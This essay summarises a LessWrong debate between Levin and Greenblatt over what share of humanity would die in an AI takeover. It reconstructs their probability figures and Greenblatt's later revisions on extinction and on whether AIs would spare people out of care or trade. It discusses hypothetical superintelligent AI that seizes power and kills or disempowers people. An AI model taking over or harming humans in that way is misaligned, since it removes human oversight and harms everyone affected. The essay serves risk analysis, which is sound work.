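In a 2026 LessWrong response to Greenblatt, Levin estimates that about 89 per cent of people would die in an AI takeover. He expects either few deaths or nearly total extermination, because people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight, and would either stop the AI or force it to destroy them. He compares this to fatal airliner crashes, of which about half kill everyone on board and few kill an intermediate share.

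The comparison overstates how rare partial disasters are, because humanity is spread over a planet rather than sharing one aircraft. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people. Levin's argument that people would resist is stronger. It makes the middle cases look odd, because in them an AI lets billions die but leaves the angry survivors alone.

His 89 per cent also seems to depend on what he counts as a takeover. He gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a few people in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer. One can reproduce his figure by assuming that about half of people die in the middle cases and that every takeover kills at least 1 per cent:

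(29 + 4) / (29 + 8) ≈ 89 per cent.

If another 10 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed almost nobody, the result would fall to 33/47, or about 70 per cent. So he and Greenblatt may disagree partly about how often a takeover would kill almost nobody.

These figures are all personal judgements, not derived from data, and Greenblatt describes his own as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He also thinks people should act much the same whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 per cent of them, since the survivors would be disempowered either way.

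By January 2026 he was somewhat more pessimistic. In a comment under the notes, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity from about 25 per cent to 35 per cent. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at 25 per cent, and said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction. If this 25 per cent covers only expansion and his other figures still hold, the total chance of extinction would rise to about 34 per cent.

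In the same comment, he guessed that there was a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough about people for their own sake to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping them alive. He gave a 75 per cent chance that trade would provide a large enough incentive, provided that the AIs cared about such trades and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If these chances were independent, there would be at least one reason to spare people about 84 per cent of the time, close to his original 85 per cent. But he accepts that the chances are linked, because a universe in which few minds care about strangers would contain fewer kind AIs and also fewer minds offering to trade for human survival.
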